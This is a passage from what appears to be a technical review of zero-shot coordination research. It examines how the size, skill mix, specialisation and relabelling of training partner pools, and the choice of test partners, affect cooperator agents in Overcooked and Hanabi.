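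In the experiment, the researchers used MEP to create pools of Alices of different sizes, then trained a single Bob with each pool and tested him with Alices from a separate pool. As the pool grew, the single Bob settled on a fixed policy that did tolerably well across partners instead of adapting to each one. They also built an agent that chooses among several specialist Bobs. It performed about as well as the single Bob when the pool was small and better when the pool was large.

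A Bob who has learned to remember signals can work with conventions he never saw in training. He needs enough variety in training to make remembering worthwhile, but not all 24 conventions. Coverage matters most for cooperators that store a collection of responses and choose among them.

The researchers then applied their specialist method to Overcooked. It begins by sorting the training partners into groups. Every partner in the pool was trained as half of a pair, so the program can swap members between two pairs and see how much reward survives:

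$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}$$

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two members of pair *A*, and *J* is again the expected reward. If both pairs earn 200 with their usual partners and 180 after the swap, their similarity is 0.9. If they earn only 20 after the swap, it is 0.1. The program groups similar pairs and trains one specialist for each group.

During a game, the agent must identify which group its new partner resembles. It uses one prediction model for each group and a general model trained on all the groups. Each model predicts the partner's next meaningful action, such as taking an onion or delivering a soup. The agent picks the specialist for the group whose model's predictions have been closest to the general model's so far. At the start of the game, it has no evidence about the partner, so it picks a specialist at random.

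The researchers varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit and tested each agent with 25 unfamiliar partners. Both the specialist method and a single cooperator trained on the whole pool improved as the pool grew, but the specialist method improved more. The paper plots these scores without giving their values, so the size of the improvements is less clear than their direction.

The single cooperator also improved as the pool grew, so it was able to use some of the extra variety. In this kitchen, at least, failure to adapt reduced the benefit of a larger pool but did not remove it.

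Other tests, all with pools of ten partners, support the view that adapting during a game helps. Scores fell when the researchers removed the part that matches specialists to partners, and when they let the agent reconsider its choice less often. The specialist method also chose the same action as the partner's original teammate more often than the single cooperator did, but this measure is only a rough guide to performance. A rival method, CBPR, matched the original teammate even more often but had a lower average score.

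The main weakness of the comparison is that the two agents may have had different amounts of training. The paper lists 40 million training steps for each agent trained to respond to partners. The single cooperator is one such agent, while the specialist method trains three, one for each group of partners, for a total of 120 million steps. Some of the specialist method's advantage could therefore come from extra training. The error bars don't account for this, and they show variation between evaluation seeds, not between training runs.

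### Less practice with each partner

When total training stays fixed, adding partners can lower scores even if the new partners are useful. For example, if a cooperator needs 5 million steps to master a convention and has 60 million in total, split evenly, it can master eight conventions with 7.5 million steps on each. With 15 conventions, it gets only 4 million steps on each and masters none.

The experiments on pool size handled this in different ways. In the table, practice per partner is total practice divided by pool size. The figures for the single cooperator are correct only if its total of 40 million steps was the same for every pool size.

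| Experiment | Pool sizes | Total practice | Practice per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, FCP, MEP and TrajeDi | 12, 24, 36 | 50, 80, 100 million steps | 4.2, 3.3, 2.8 million steps |
| Wang and colleagues, COLE | 25, 50, 75 | 50, 100, 150 million steps | 2 million steps throughout |
| *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation*, single cooperator | 5, 75 | 40 million steps | 8, 0.5 million steps |
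| Hui and colleagues | 2, 5, 8, 15 | 500 epochs | 250, 100, 63, 33 epochs |

COLE provides some evidence that a lack of practice is not always what limits gains. Its total training rose in proportion to its population, yet its results did not improve when the population grew from 50 to 75. Repetition is a better explanation in that case. The evidence isn't conclusive, because COLE adds partners as it trains but keeps each generation at 1 million steps, so later generations spread the same number of steps over more partners.

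The results for the single cooperator in Counter Circuit suggest the same thing. If its training budget was fixed, its practice with each partner fell by a factor of 15 from the smallest pool to the largest, to only half a million steps, but its score still rose. Many of the 75 partners probably called for similar responses, so practice with one would have helped with others.

In the coverage model, doubling the pool from 32 to 64 partners halves the practice with each partner but raises the expected number of distinct conventions only from 17.9 to 22.4. Average practice per convention therefore falls by only about 20 per cent. However, a convention that only one of the 64 partners follows gets one sixty-fourth of the total practice, which can leave the cooperator little chance to learn it.

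Too little practice with each partner is a more plausible explanation for the Hanabi scores that fell when the pool grew from eight partners to 15. Hui and colleagues used the same number of epochs at every pool size, and the learning program always stored 35,000 items of past play and drew 128 at a time to update the network. If the stored play was spread evenly over the pool, each update used about 16 examples per partner with eight partners and fewer than nine with 15.

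The partners were learning at the same time, and a cooperator that practises with half-trained partners can learn to compensate for mistakes that better partners would not make.

ScaPT's result may also be due to too much pressure on partners to differ. Its training objective discourages every other partner from choosing the action that one partner has just taken, which adds seven penalties with eight partners and 14 with 15. If the weight on each penalty stayed the same, the total pressure doubled. In a separate ScaPT test on two-player Hanabi, too much of this pressure made the partners play worse without making them more varied. This can't fully explain the drop in scores, because MEP uses a different diversity bonus and its within-method score fell even further.

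Hui and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that each algorithm has its own best pool size, but their experiment shows only the best size for 500 epochs of training.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The signalling game would be a good place to separate these explanations, because an experimenter can write an Alice for each of the 24 conventions and know exactly what is in the pool. The experimenter could start with a pool of 24 Alices, four for each of six conventions, and train a Bob with it. Bob would then be tested on all 24 conventions, with separate scores for the six he trained on and the 18 he didn't.

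Three changes to this set-up would test the three causes:

| Change | Result if the cause matters |
|---|---|
| Spread the 24 Alices over 12 conventions instead of six | Repetition: the average over all 24 conventions rises |
| Give Bob a label, in training and testing, for each convention in the pool | Failure to adapt: his score on familiar conventions rises |
| Double the total training | Too little practice: his score on familiar conventions rises |

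Longer training could help Bob by giving him enough practice with each convention or by giving him time to discover that remembering signals is worthwhile. Doubling the training both with and without a label that tells Bob which convention Alice follows would distinguish these explanations. With the label, Bob doesn't need to work out the convention, so if longer training helps only the Bob without it, the difficulty was in learning to adapt. If it helps both, they needed more practice with the conventions themselves.

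Trying every combination gives eight conditions. The same design could work in Overcooked if the experimenter first sorted the partners by how well they play with one another. Teiletche and colleagues already covered part of this design on a small scale with pools filled out with copies. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports that each agent that responds to partners takes one to two hours to train on a graphics processor. At that rate, ten training runs in each of the eight conditions would take about 80 to 160 processor-hours for one kitchen, not counting the time to train the partners.

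## The skill levels and kinds of partner in the training pool

A cooperator learns different things from a pool of 32 beginners than from a pool of 32 experts. What it learns also depends on whether its partners stick to one way of playing or adapt to whatever the cooperator does.

### Beginners

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues tested which parts of FCP matter by training three altered versions. The first dropped the checkpoints and kept only the finished agents. The second kept the checkpoints and varied the partners' neural networks, which were either 16 or 256 units wide, with or without memory. The third varied the networks and dropped the checkpoints. Every pool came from 32 training runs.

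The table gives mean deliveries per game over the five classic layouts, with standard deviations over five training seeds.

| Version of FCP | With human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.6 ± 0.5 | 11.2 ± 0.1 | 8.6 ± 0.2 |
| No checkpoints | 4.7 ± 0.4 | 6.9 ± 0.1 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Varied networks | 9.9 ± 0.6 | 11.1 ± 0.4 | 8.4 ± 0.4 |
| Varied networks, no checkpoints | 7.0 ± 0.8 | 8.6 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 0.5 |

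Cooperators trained without checkpoints in the pool made less than half as many deliveries with the human proxy and almost none with random agents. Varying the networks recovered part of this loss, but gave no further benefit when the pool included checkpoints.

Dropping the checkpoints also shrinks the pool from 96 policies to 32, so some of the loss could be due to size. Size isn't the only factor, because the cooperators trained with the two 32-policy pools without checkpoints still differ by 2.3 deliveries with the human proxy. That difference may partly reflect skill, since a small network without memory probably plays worse than a large one with memory. To isolate the effect of the checkpoints, an experimenter could compare FCP's pool with 96 finished agents from 96 separate runs. That would triple the amount of training needed for the partners, whereas checkpoints can be saved from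 runs the experimenter needs anyway.

The choice of test partners also favours FCP. The random agents are untrained networks, as is a third of FCP's training pool, and Strouse and colleagues concede that FCP's success with these agents may not be surprising. The varied self-play agents also include partly trained copies, as FCP's pool does. The human proxy resembles the pool least, so the fall from 10.6 to 4.7 with that partner is the most informative result in the table.

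Strouse and colleagues also compared the two versions in a study with 114 people, who delivered more soups with the cooperator that had trained with checkpoints (p < 0.001). Recordings of the games show that people stood still most of the time, which may explain this, because a cooperator that practises only with finished agents rarely sees a partner stand still. One participant noticed that some partners got "stuck" until the participant moved out of their way.

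This helps explain why checkpoints brought no visible benefit in Teiletche and colleagues' experiment. Their test partners were programs that each did one job reliably, so practice with hesitant partners was of little use. Neither experiment shows which checkpoints matter. Comparing a pool that adds only the untrained copies with one that adds only the half-trained ones would show this.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that cooperators that had practised with slow, inconsistent partners did no worse with competent ones. Such practice could have taught a cooperator to do everything itself and waste the help of a good partner. The researchers trained cooperators with four kinds of pool, one of which contained partners that reacted late and inconsistently. They trained ten cooperators per pool and tested them with 15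 new partners of each kind.

All four kinds of cooperator earned their lowest returns with the slow partners, including those that had trained with such partners. A partner that reacts late limits what anyone can earn with it, so the low returns don't necessarily mean the cooperators coordinated badly. Returns also varied more across the 15 slow partners, with a standard deviation of more than 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 points in the other pools. An average over slow partners therefore depends heavily on which ones the experimenter includes.

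### Experts

Wang and colleagues divided their test partners into experts, the half with the higher self-play scores, and moderate partners, the other half. Every method they tested came less close to the best response, as measured by BR-Prox, with experts than with moderate partners. Larger training pools also helped less with experts.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the training pools, even when large, contain too few experts who play differently from one another. This is plausible for FCP. If its pool of 36 partners consists of 12 runs with three checkpoints each, only 12 partners are fully trained. In a game with 24 equally common conventions, 12 independent experts would cover about 40 per cent of the conventions on average. The 24 less-trained partners would add practice with weaker play, but few new expert conventions.

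BR-Prox could be lower with experts even if the training pool contained plenty of them. When the partner is a beginner, even a specialist trained for that partner has to do most of the cooking alone, so any competent cooperator can do nearly as well. A specialist trained for an expert can divide the work precisely, and a cooperator that expects a different division falls much further behind the specialist.

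Self-play scores can also miss skilled partners. Wang and colleagues gave their test partners private preferences, and some lose 20 points of private reward whenever they deliver a soup. Two copies of such a partner might fill every pot and serve nothing. Their self-play score of zero would put them in the moderate group, even though either could be an excellent partner for someone who serves. The moderate group may therefore include both beginners and skilled partners that avoid one task.

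The test set also includes earlier checkpoints, saved when the partner earned about half its final score with its best response. FCP takes its middle checkpoints at a similar stage of training, so it may have an advantage with these moderate partners that it doesn't have with experts.

A direct test of Wang and colleagues' explanation would replace some checkpoints with finished agents that follow different conventions, while keeping the pool size and total practice fixed. If BR-Prox with expert partners then rose, a shortage of varied experts would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the next step would be to examine the cooperator's ability to adapt.

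### Specialists

A partner that can do every job may be less useful for training than one that will do only one. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, studied this in a version of Overcooked with six recipes, measuring the variety of a pool separately from the specialisation of its members.

Both measures use entropy, which is zero when an outcome is always the same and rises as it becomes less predictable. Let *X* be the recipe a pair completes and *P* the partner drawn from the pool. Then

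$$\text{diversity}=H(X),\qquad \text{specialisation}=-H(X\mid P)$$

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the recipes completed across the whole pool. *H*(*X* | *P*) is the average entropy that remains once we know which partner is playing. Subtracting the second from the first gives the mutual information between partner and recipe, which is how much knowing the partner tells us about the recipe.

Three invented pools of six partners show why diversity alone is not enough. The figures are in bits.

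| Pool | Diversity | Specialisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each partner always cooks a different recipe | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 |
| Every partner cooks all six recipes equally often | 2.58 | −2.58 | 0 |
| Every partner always cooks the same recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two pools are equally diverse, but they give the cooperator different practice. In the first, the cooperator has to learn all six recipes to do well with every partner. In the second, its partners may help with whichever recipe it starts, so it can rely on one and neglect the rest. Something like this happened in the experiment, where cooperators trained with unspecialised partners mostly cooked two of the six recipes. Such a cooperator is badly prepared for a partner who makes only one of the other four.

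Specialists can have a different fault, which is to depend on something only their usual teammate does. Charakorn and colleagues call this overfitness. They measure it by pairing each partner with an "oracle generalist", an agent that can already cooperate on every recipe, and recording how often the pair fails. An overfit partner succeeds with its usual teammate but fails with the generalist.

Methods that reward partners for being incompatible, such as BRDiv and CoMeDi, can encourage sabotage, because recognising outsiders helps a partner earn the reward for doing badly with them. A partner might wait for a particular opening move, then cook normally if it sees the move and get in the way if it doesn't. A pool of such partners would look varied and specialised, but a cooperator could learn little from it except the opening moves.

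Charakorn and colleagues made two altered versions of a pool of specialists, one less specialised and one more overfit. Cooperators trained with either altered pool were less robust with new partners than those trained with the original specialists. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing methods because they changed the properties deliberately.

*Diversity Is Not All You Need* also presents SpecTRL, a method for repairing pools made by rewarding incompatibility. SpecTRL trains a new agent alongside each overfit partner and rewards the new agent when the pair completes a recipe. The new agent has to get the old partner to cooperate, and so learns the partner's speciality. The new agents then replace the old ones in the training pool. A second version also has the new agent imitate the old partner's choices, which makes training more stable. The paper reports that the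 repaired pools produced more robust cooperators than the original pools.

These measures depend on what experimenters record. If they record only the recipe, two partners who both make tomato soup count as identical even if one passes on the left and the other on the right. The classic Overcooked layouts have a single recipe, so experimenters would have to record something else, such as who fills the pot and who serves.

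### Partners that can change convention

Many training partners follow one convention whatever the cooperator does, but the adaptive partners that Sriraman and colleagues added to their pool can switch.

This extra practice made no difference when the test partners had fixed conventions, or when every convention was worth the same. The cooperator did better than the alternatives when its partner could adapt and some conventions were worth more than others.

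Suppose one convention earns 5 points and another earns 10, and the partner begins with the first. A cooperator that has practised only with inflexible partners has learned to follow at once, because holding out never raised its score. Sriraman and colleagues' cooperator keeps signalling the better convention if it detects that the partner can adapt, and otherwise has to accept the 5 points. A benchmark with only fixed partners would not show the benefit of this training, although people can often change their approach during a game.

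### Three kinds of pool at the same size

Li, Shi and colleagues built three pools, one each using FCP, MEP and behaviour preferences. Agents in the behaviour-preference pool received extra reward for particular activities, such as boiling rice or washing dishes. All three pools had the same number of training runs and checkpoints, which removes the differences in size that complicate the FCP ablation.

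They compared three ways of training a cooperator from these pools. The simplest trains a single best response to the whole pool. GAMMA learns a model of how the partners behave and uses it to generate more partners. TALENTS, their own method, also generates partners, but sorts them into types and learns to adjust its actions for each type. During a game, it keeps revising its estimate of which type its partner is.

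The test partners were 12 new agents with behaviour preferences. The kitchens had two recipes and orders that expired if the cooks took too long. The table gives scores averaged over the three kinds of training pool.

| Cooperator | Open | Hallway | Ring | Forced Coordination | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 461.02 | 688.48 | 547.22 | 28.26 | 431.25 |
| GAMMA | 418.41 | 376.82 | 454.48 | 41.10 | 322.70 |
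| Single best response | 386.96 | 231.72 | 90.34 | 69.70 | 194.68 |

The scores are averages over the three pools, so they don't show which kind of pool produced the best cooperators. Separate scores would still need to be interpreted carefully, because the behaviour-preference pool and the test partners come from the same procedure. Cooperators trained with that pool would have an advantage with the test partners that might not carry over to others.

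A cooperator's average score can depend heavily on how it uses its pool. TALENTS scored more than twice as much overall as the single best response, and about six times as much in the Ring kitchen. Part of its lead may come from broader experience, because its partner model learned from games between agents from all three pools.

The order reversed in Forced Coordination, where the single best response scored about two and a half times as much as TALENTS. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that this kitchen requires a rigid division of work, so preparing for many kinds of partner, including uncooperative ones, may hurt performance. Scores in this kitchen are so low that the reversal barely affects the overall average. TALENTS trails the single best response by 41 points here but leads it by 457 in Hallway.

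### Relabelling the partners

An experimenter can also add conventions to a pool without training more partners. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) do this in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* by relabelling interchangeable parts of the game, such as the colours in Hanabi. If a partner uses a blue hint to mean "play your leftmost card", swapping blue and red gives the cooperator practice with a partner who uses a red hint to mean the same thing.

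The program relabels what the cooperator sees, lets the cooperator choose an action and translates that action back into the original labels, all without changing the partner. Hanabi's five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, so one trained partner can supply up to 120 versions of its conventions without increasing the published pool size.

Hammond and colleagues first tried relabelling in a version of the lever game in which all ten levers are worth a point. The game has two rounds, and in the second each player can see which lever the other pulled in the first. If there are five training partners and each always pulls a different lever, a cooperator could learn five separate rules, such as "if the partner pulled lever 3, pull lever 3", and have no rule for the other five levers. With relabelling, a partner's lever can appear to be any of the ten, so the cooperator has reason to learn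 the general rule of copying its partner. In the experiment, which used 30 seeds, relabelling improved scores with new partners.

They then trained Hanabi cooperators with two families of partners, using pools of three sizes for each. Partners in the first family learned by simplified action decoding (SAD), which helps players infer information from one another's actions. Those in the second learned by independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each player treats its teammates as part of the environment. Relabelling raised scores with new partners from the same family by up to 17 per cent. It helped strongly with SAD partners and less with IQL partners, and made no detectable difference with a single IQL partner. It also improved scores with partners trained by a third method, Other-Play.

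The benefit should depend on how far the partners' conventions rely on arbitrary labels. Hammond and colleagues measure this before training the cooperator, with a score they call augmentation impact:

$$\text{AugImp}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|J(P_1,P_2)-J(\phi(P_1),P_2)\right|\,\right]$$

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are partners drawn at random from the pool, and φ is a random relabelling. If a pair scores 20 before relabelling and 5 afterwards, it contributes 15. If both partners treat the oldest card as the safest to discard, changing the colours doesn't affect that habit, so it contributes nothing.

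The measure can miss label-based conventions when the partners already use incompatible ones. Two agents that read colour hints differently might score 2 together both before and after relabelling, so the measure would show no impact even though each agent relies heavily on colour.

Hammond and colleagues also relabelled the test partners to get more varied test games from the same agents. If separate training runs already choose colours evenly at random, relabelling produces conventions that new runs could have produced. In that case, it shouldn't change the average much or give much advantage to cooperators that had practised with relabelling.

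Relabelling can't create a new style of play. In the lever game, a partner that always repeats its first choice still does so under any relabelling, so the cooperator gets no practice with partners that switch levers between rounds. In Hanabi, 120 relabelled versions of one partner all take the same risks and give hints at the same moments. Training a second partner could add a habit that none of those versions has.

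## How the choice of test partners changes the ranking of methods

Methods can rank differently when they are tested with different partners. In one Overcooked kitchen, COLE ranked first of five methods with self-play partners but fourth with people. One likely cause is that a method tends to do well when the test partners behave like those in its training pool.

### The kinds of test partner

Wang and colleagues list the test partners that earlier Overcooked projects used. Nine projects tested with models that imitate recorded human play, eight with people, four with self-play agents, three with cooperators from zero-shot methods and two with hand-written programs. Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ZSC-Eval, uses behaviour-preferring agents, whose private rewards favour some behaviours and penalise others. Each kind of partner can favour some methods over others.

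| Test partner | Where its behaviour comes from | Cooperators it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their own habits, which change with practice | Those that cope with pauses and hesitation |
| Human-imitating model | Recordings of human play | Those that suit a typical recorded player |
| Self-play agents | Training with copies of themselves | Those with self-play pools, such as FCP |
| Other methods' cooperators | Practice with their own pools | Those whose pools resemble the rivals' pools |
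| Scripted agents | Rules that the experimenter writes | Those that practised with single-minded partners |
| Behaviour-preferring agents | Private rewards that the experimenter chooses | HSP, whose pool also has private preferences |

Self-play agents are easy to produce as test partners, but when Wang and colleagues compared two groups trained from different seeds, the groups behaved much alike. An FCP cooperator trains with self-play agents, so it has already practised with partners similar to the ones it meets in such a test.

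Testing with other methods' cooperators raises a different problem. If every method plays with every other, some cooperators are paired with agents trained by the same method, or even with agents from their own training pool. Excluding those pairings gives each method a different set of partners. This puts the strongest method at a disadvantage, because it is the only one not tested with the strongest cooperators.

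Suppose that agents from methods A, B and C contribute 60, 30 and 20 points to any game, and that a pair's score is the sum of its two contributions. A and B together earn 90, A and C earn 80, and B and C earn 50. Across their partners, A averages 85 and B averages 70, so the 30-point difference between them shrinks to 15. The ranking is still correct here, but it might not be if some pairs also had clashing conventions.

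### How ZSC-Eval builds its partners

Wang and colleagues wanted test partners that were cheap to make, varied in behaviour and independent of human recordings. They begin by giving each candidate a reward of its own:

$$r_w = r + \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j$$

Here *r* is the game's ordinary reward, φⱼ records whether event *j* has just happened, and *w*ⱼ is a weight that sets the candidate's bonus or penalty for that event. The events include taking an onion, putting an ingredient in a pot and delivering a soup. The program samples the weights from a short list of values between −20 and 20, and each candidate has at most three nonzero weights.

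For example, a candidate with a weight of −20 on delivering a soup gains nothing from delivering one itself, because the penalty cancels the game's 20 points. It gains all 20 when its teammate delivers the soup. Keeping *r* in the formula discourages candidates from sabotaging the game.

Each candidate then trains with one teammate. The candidate learns from its private reward and the teammate from the ordinary reward, so the teammate becomes an approximate best response to the candidate. Wang and colleagues discarded any pair that couldn't deliver a soup, which left up to 194 candidates per kitchen.

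The program chooses among the candidates by comparing their best responses. It counts the events in each best response's games, then measures the similarity of two responses by multiplying their counts for each event and adding up the products. These similarities form a square matrix, and the program searches for the group of candidates whose matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is large when the responses have high counts of different events and small when their counts are nearly proportional.

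In an invented example with two events, the best response to candidate A puts nine onions in pots and delivers one soup, written as (9, 1). The best responses to B and C are (8, 2) and (2, 8).

| Pair | Similarity matrix | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 82, 74 / 74, 68 | 100 |
| B and C | 68, 32 / 32, 68 | 3,600 |
| A and C | 82, 26 / 26, 68 | 4,900 |

The program would pick A and C, which call for opposite kinds of help. If it had to pick all three, the determinant would be zero, as it is whenever there are more responses than kinds of event. The method therefore can't tell one large group from another unless the experimenter records many kinds of event.

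Checking every possible group would take too long, so the program draws groups at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best one it finds. Finally, Wang and colleagues add the half-skilled checkpoints of the chosen partners.

The designer's list of events limits what these partners can prefer. In Overcooked, Wang and colleagues fix the weights on movement and on using counters at zero, so no partner is rewarded for walking clockwise or for passing onions across a counter. Such habits can still emerge in training, and the partners selected for Coordination Ring did lead to more counter use. But ZSC-Eval varies partners' preferences for jobs more directly than their conventions about routes.

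ZSC-Eval's way of generating partners is also close to HSP's. To form its training pool, HSP keeps half of its agents with private preferences and mixes them with MEP partners. In Wang and colleagues' 27 comparisons, covering nine kitchens and three pool sizes, HSP came first in 13 and MEP in eight. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of HSP's success comes from the resemblance, so the comparison with people matters.

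### Checking the rankings against people

Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university and obtained valid data from 145. Each participant played with seven cooperators in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, for about a minute per game. The order was random, and participants could tell the cooperators apart only by the colour of their hats.

The table gives the ranks that Wang and colleagues report for five methods. They measure agreement with the human ranking by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The last column gives the correlation with plain self-play excluded.

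| Kitchen | Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation, five methods | Correlation, four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| | ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Human-imitating model | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
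| | ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Human-imitating model | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The formula for *n* methods is

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. In Counter Circuit, HSP falls from first with people to fourth with self-play agents, and COLE rises from fourth to first. Both differences are 3 and the others are 0, so the squares add up to 18. With five methods, the correlation is 1 − 108/120, or 0.10.

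Even this low correlation overstates how well the self-play test reproduces the human order, because it includes plain self-play, which ranks last with every kind of partner. Without plain self-play, the squared rank differences still add up to 18 but the denominator falls to 60, so the correlation becomes 1 − 108/60, or −0.8. The self-play test therefore nearly reverses the human order of the four methods designed for zero-shot coordination.

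Overlap between training and test partners explains part of the change in ranking. HSP trains with partners that have unusual preferences, which helps little with ordinary self-play agents, and it drops to fourth place in both kitchens when tested with them. But FCP trains with self-play agents, so overlap should help it most, yet it never ranks higher with self-play partners than with people. COLE gains the most, and the reason isn't clear from the ranks.

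The results support ZSC-Eval less strongly in Coordination Ring than in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval and the human-imitating model rank the methods in the same order, so the results there give no reason to prefer either. Both rank HSP one place higher than people do. Overlap could explain this difference for ZSC-Eval but not for the model.

A correlation of 0.90 is also weaker evidence than it looks with so few methods. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders. One matches the human order exactly and four others differ only by swapping two neighbours, so a random ranking reaches 0.90 or more about 4 per cent of the time. If we assume that plain self-play comes last, only 24 orders remain, and four of them (17 per cent) match the human order at least as well as ZSC-Eval's ranking does in Coordination Ring.

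In Counter Circuit, ZSC-Eval matches the human order exactly, which a random ranking of the four remaining methods would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing. The human-imitating model does much worse there, ranking MEP first and HSP third, whereas people ranked HSP first and MEP third. ZSC-Eval's advantage over the model therefore comes from this one kitchen.

### A reversal in Hanabi

The largest reversal comes from off-belief learning, a 2021 method for Hanabi that limits what players may infer from each other's past moves, so that they don't develop arbitrary conventions. Hui and colleagues tested it in the two-player game by pairing its agents with agents from other runs of the same method and with their 40 outside agents, which come from self-play methods.

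| Method | With its own kind | With 40 outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |

Off-belief learning ranks first in one column and last in the other, below even plain self-play. Hui and colleagues conclude that it lacks genuine zero-shot coordination ability, because it performs well mainly with agents trained the same way.

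Defenders of off-belief learning can reply that the method was designed to make separate runs agree. With a score of 23.80 out of 25, it comes close to solving the strict version of zero-shot coordination, in which designers agree only on an algorithm. The outside agents don't meet that condition because each developed its own conventions by playing with copies of itself, and off-belief learning was not designed to decode those conventions.

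This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the method's use. Off-belief learning is the best choice in the table for someone who can choose the algorithm for every player, but not for someone who expects partners from unknown sources, at least if those partners resemble the 40 in the test. The result also doesn't show how well the method would work with people, whose conventions may be easier to guess than those of self-play agents.

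The two tests rank all the methods except off-belief learning in the same order. The rank correlation is 0.14 with all six methods and 1 without off-belief learning. Removing one method had the opposite effect in Overcooked, where it exposed a disagreement between the tests. With so few methods, readers need to see the ranks as well as the correlation.

The scores also depend on which outside agents are chosen. In Hui and colleagues' results for individual pairings, some of the 40 agents were easy for the different methods to work with and others were hard for all of them. A test set with more of the easy agents would raise every score even if no method had improved.

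### Four scripted cooks

Teiletche and colleagues report scores for each test partner separately, so readers can see how the average depends on the choice of partners. Their four scripted cooks each do part of the job in a large Overcooked kitchen. The table gives rewards averaged over five runs for their own cooperator (PopGen) and for one that practised with finished self-play agents (self-play).

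| Test partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play pool | FCP | MEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the pot | 36 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Fills and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 242 | 150 | 113 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Waits at the pot and serves | 53 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 121 | 86 | 63 | 41 | 34 |

FCP scores 150 with the partner that fills and starts the pot, and 0 with either of the partners that serve. This is because the self-play agents in its training pool spent most of their time fetching onions and loading pots, and serving made up 0 per cent of their recorded actions. FCP's cooperator therefore learned to leave the onions to its partner, which fails when the partner only serves.

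The first two partners in the table both load onions, but only the second presses the button that starts the pot, which accounts for another large difference in scores. FCP scores 150 with the second partner but only 12 with the first, when the cooperator has to press the button itself. Teiletche and colleagues' version of the game rewards each subtask, so the 11 or 12 points that three of the methods earn with the first partner may be little more than what that partner earns just by loading onions.

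CoMeDi's cooperator has the opposite tendency. Loading onions made up 68 per cent of its completed subtasks, which suits partners who only serve. CoMeDi outscores PopGen with both serve-only partners, by 141 to 53 and 112 to 53. This may be due more to its fixed tendency to do one job than to adapting to its partners.

PopGen's first place depends on the partner that fills and starts the pot. Without that partner, CoMeDi averages 88 and PopGen 47. The two serving partners require almost the same help and produce almost the same scores. If we count them as one by averaging their rows, the self-play pool's average rises to 85 and CoMeDi's falls to 73, so they swap second and third place. ZSC-Eval's selection step is meant to avoid this kind of double counting. These averages also vary widely between runs, so the exact order is uncertain even with the original four partners.

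Ranking methods by their result with their worst partner, instead of their average across partners, gives PopGen 31, CoMeDi 11, MEP 2, and FCP and the self-play pool 0. This ranking is less sensitive to duplicates, since adding a second serving partner can't lower the minimum much if both get the same result. But it is very sensitive to whether the test set includes a serving partner at all. Without the two serving partners, FCP's lowest average with any partner would be 12, slightly above CoMeDi's 11.

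### Who wrote the partners

Teiletche and colleagues wrote their test partners in advance, without a language model, and never showed them to the models that generated the training pool. The training partners therefore can't be direct copies of the test partners, but they could still resemble them, because both are programs that follow a simple description of a role. The paper's example of a generated role, an "onion-to-pot master", is close to the test partner that only fills the pot.

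The other methods trained their agents with neural networks that learned by trial and error. Part of PopGen's advantage may therefore come from training with partners that stick to one job, which prepares agents well for these tests but perhaps less well for working with people. Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only with synthetic partners and that a human study is still needed.

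*CooT* has a similar overlap between training and test partners. Wang, Chuang and colleagues train a large group of behaviour-preferring agents and draw both the training partners for their transformer and the test partners from that group. The test partners are new to the transformer, but they come from the same set of possible preferences. Of the rival methods, HSP also trains with agents of this kind while MEP does not, so comparing CooT with HSP is fairer in this respect than comparing it with MEP.

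Human participants also preferred CooT as a partner. They didn't come from CooT's pool, so their preference is evidence that its advantage doesn't depend entirely on overlap. However, preferences and scores with simulated partners measure different things, partly because people adjust to whoever they are playing with.

### Partners that adapt

A scripted partner that follows its teammate can hide a cooperator's weaknesses. Teiletche and colleagues' game of meeting at one of four landmarks shows this, because two of its test partners differ mainly in who has to adjust. One always goes to the farthest landmark, and the other goes to whichever landmark is closest to its teammate. The maximum reward is 2.

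| Test partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play pool | FCP | MEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the farthest landmark | 1.60 | 1.45 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Goes to the landmark nearest its teammate | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

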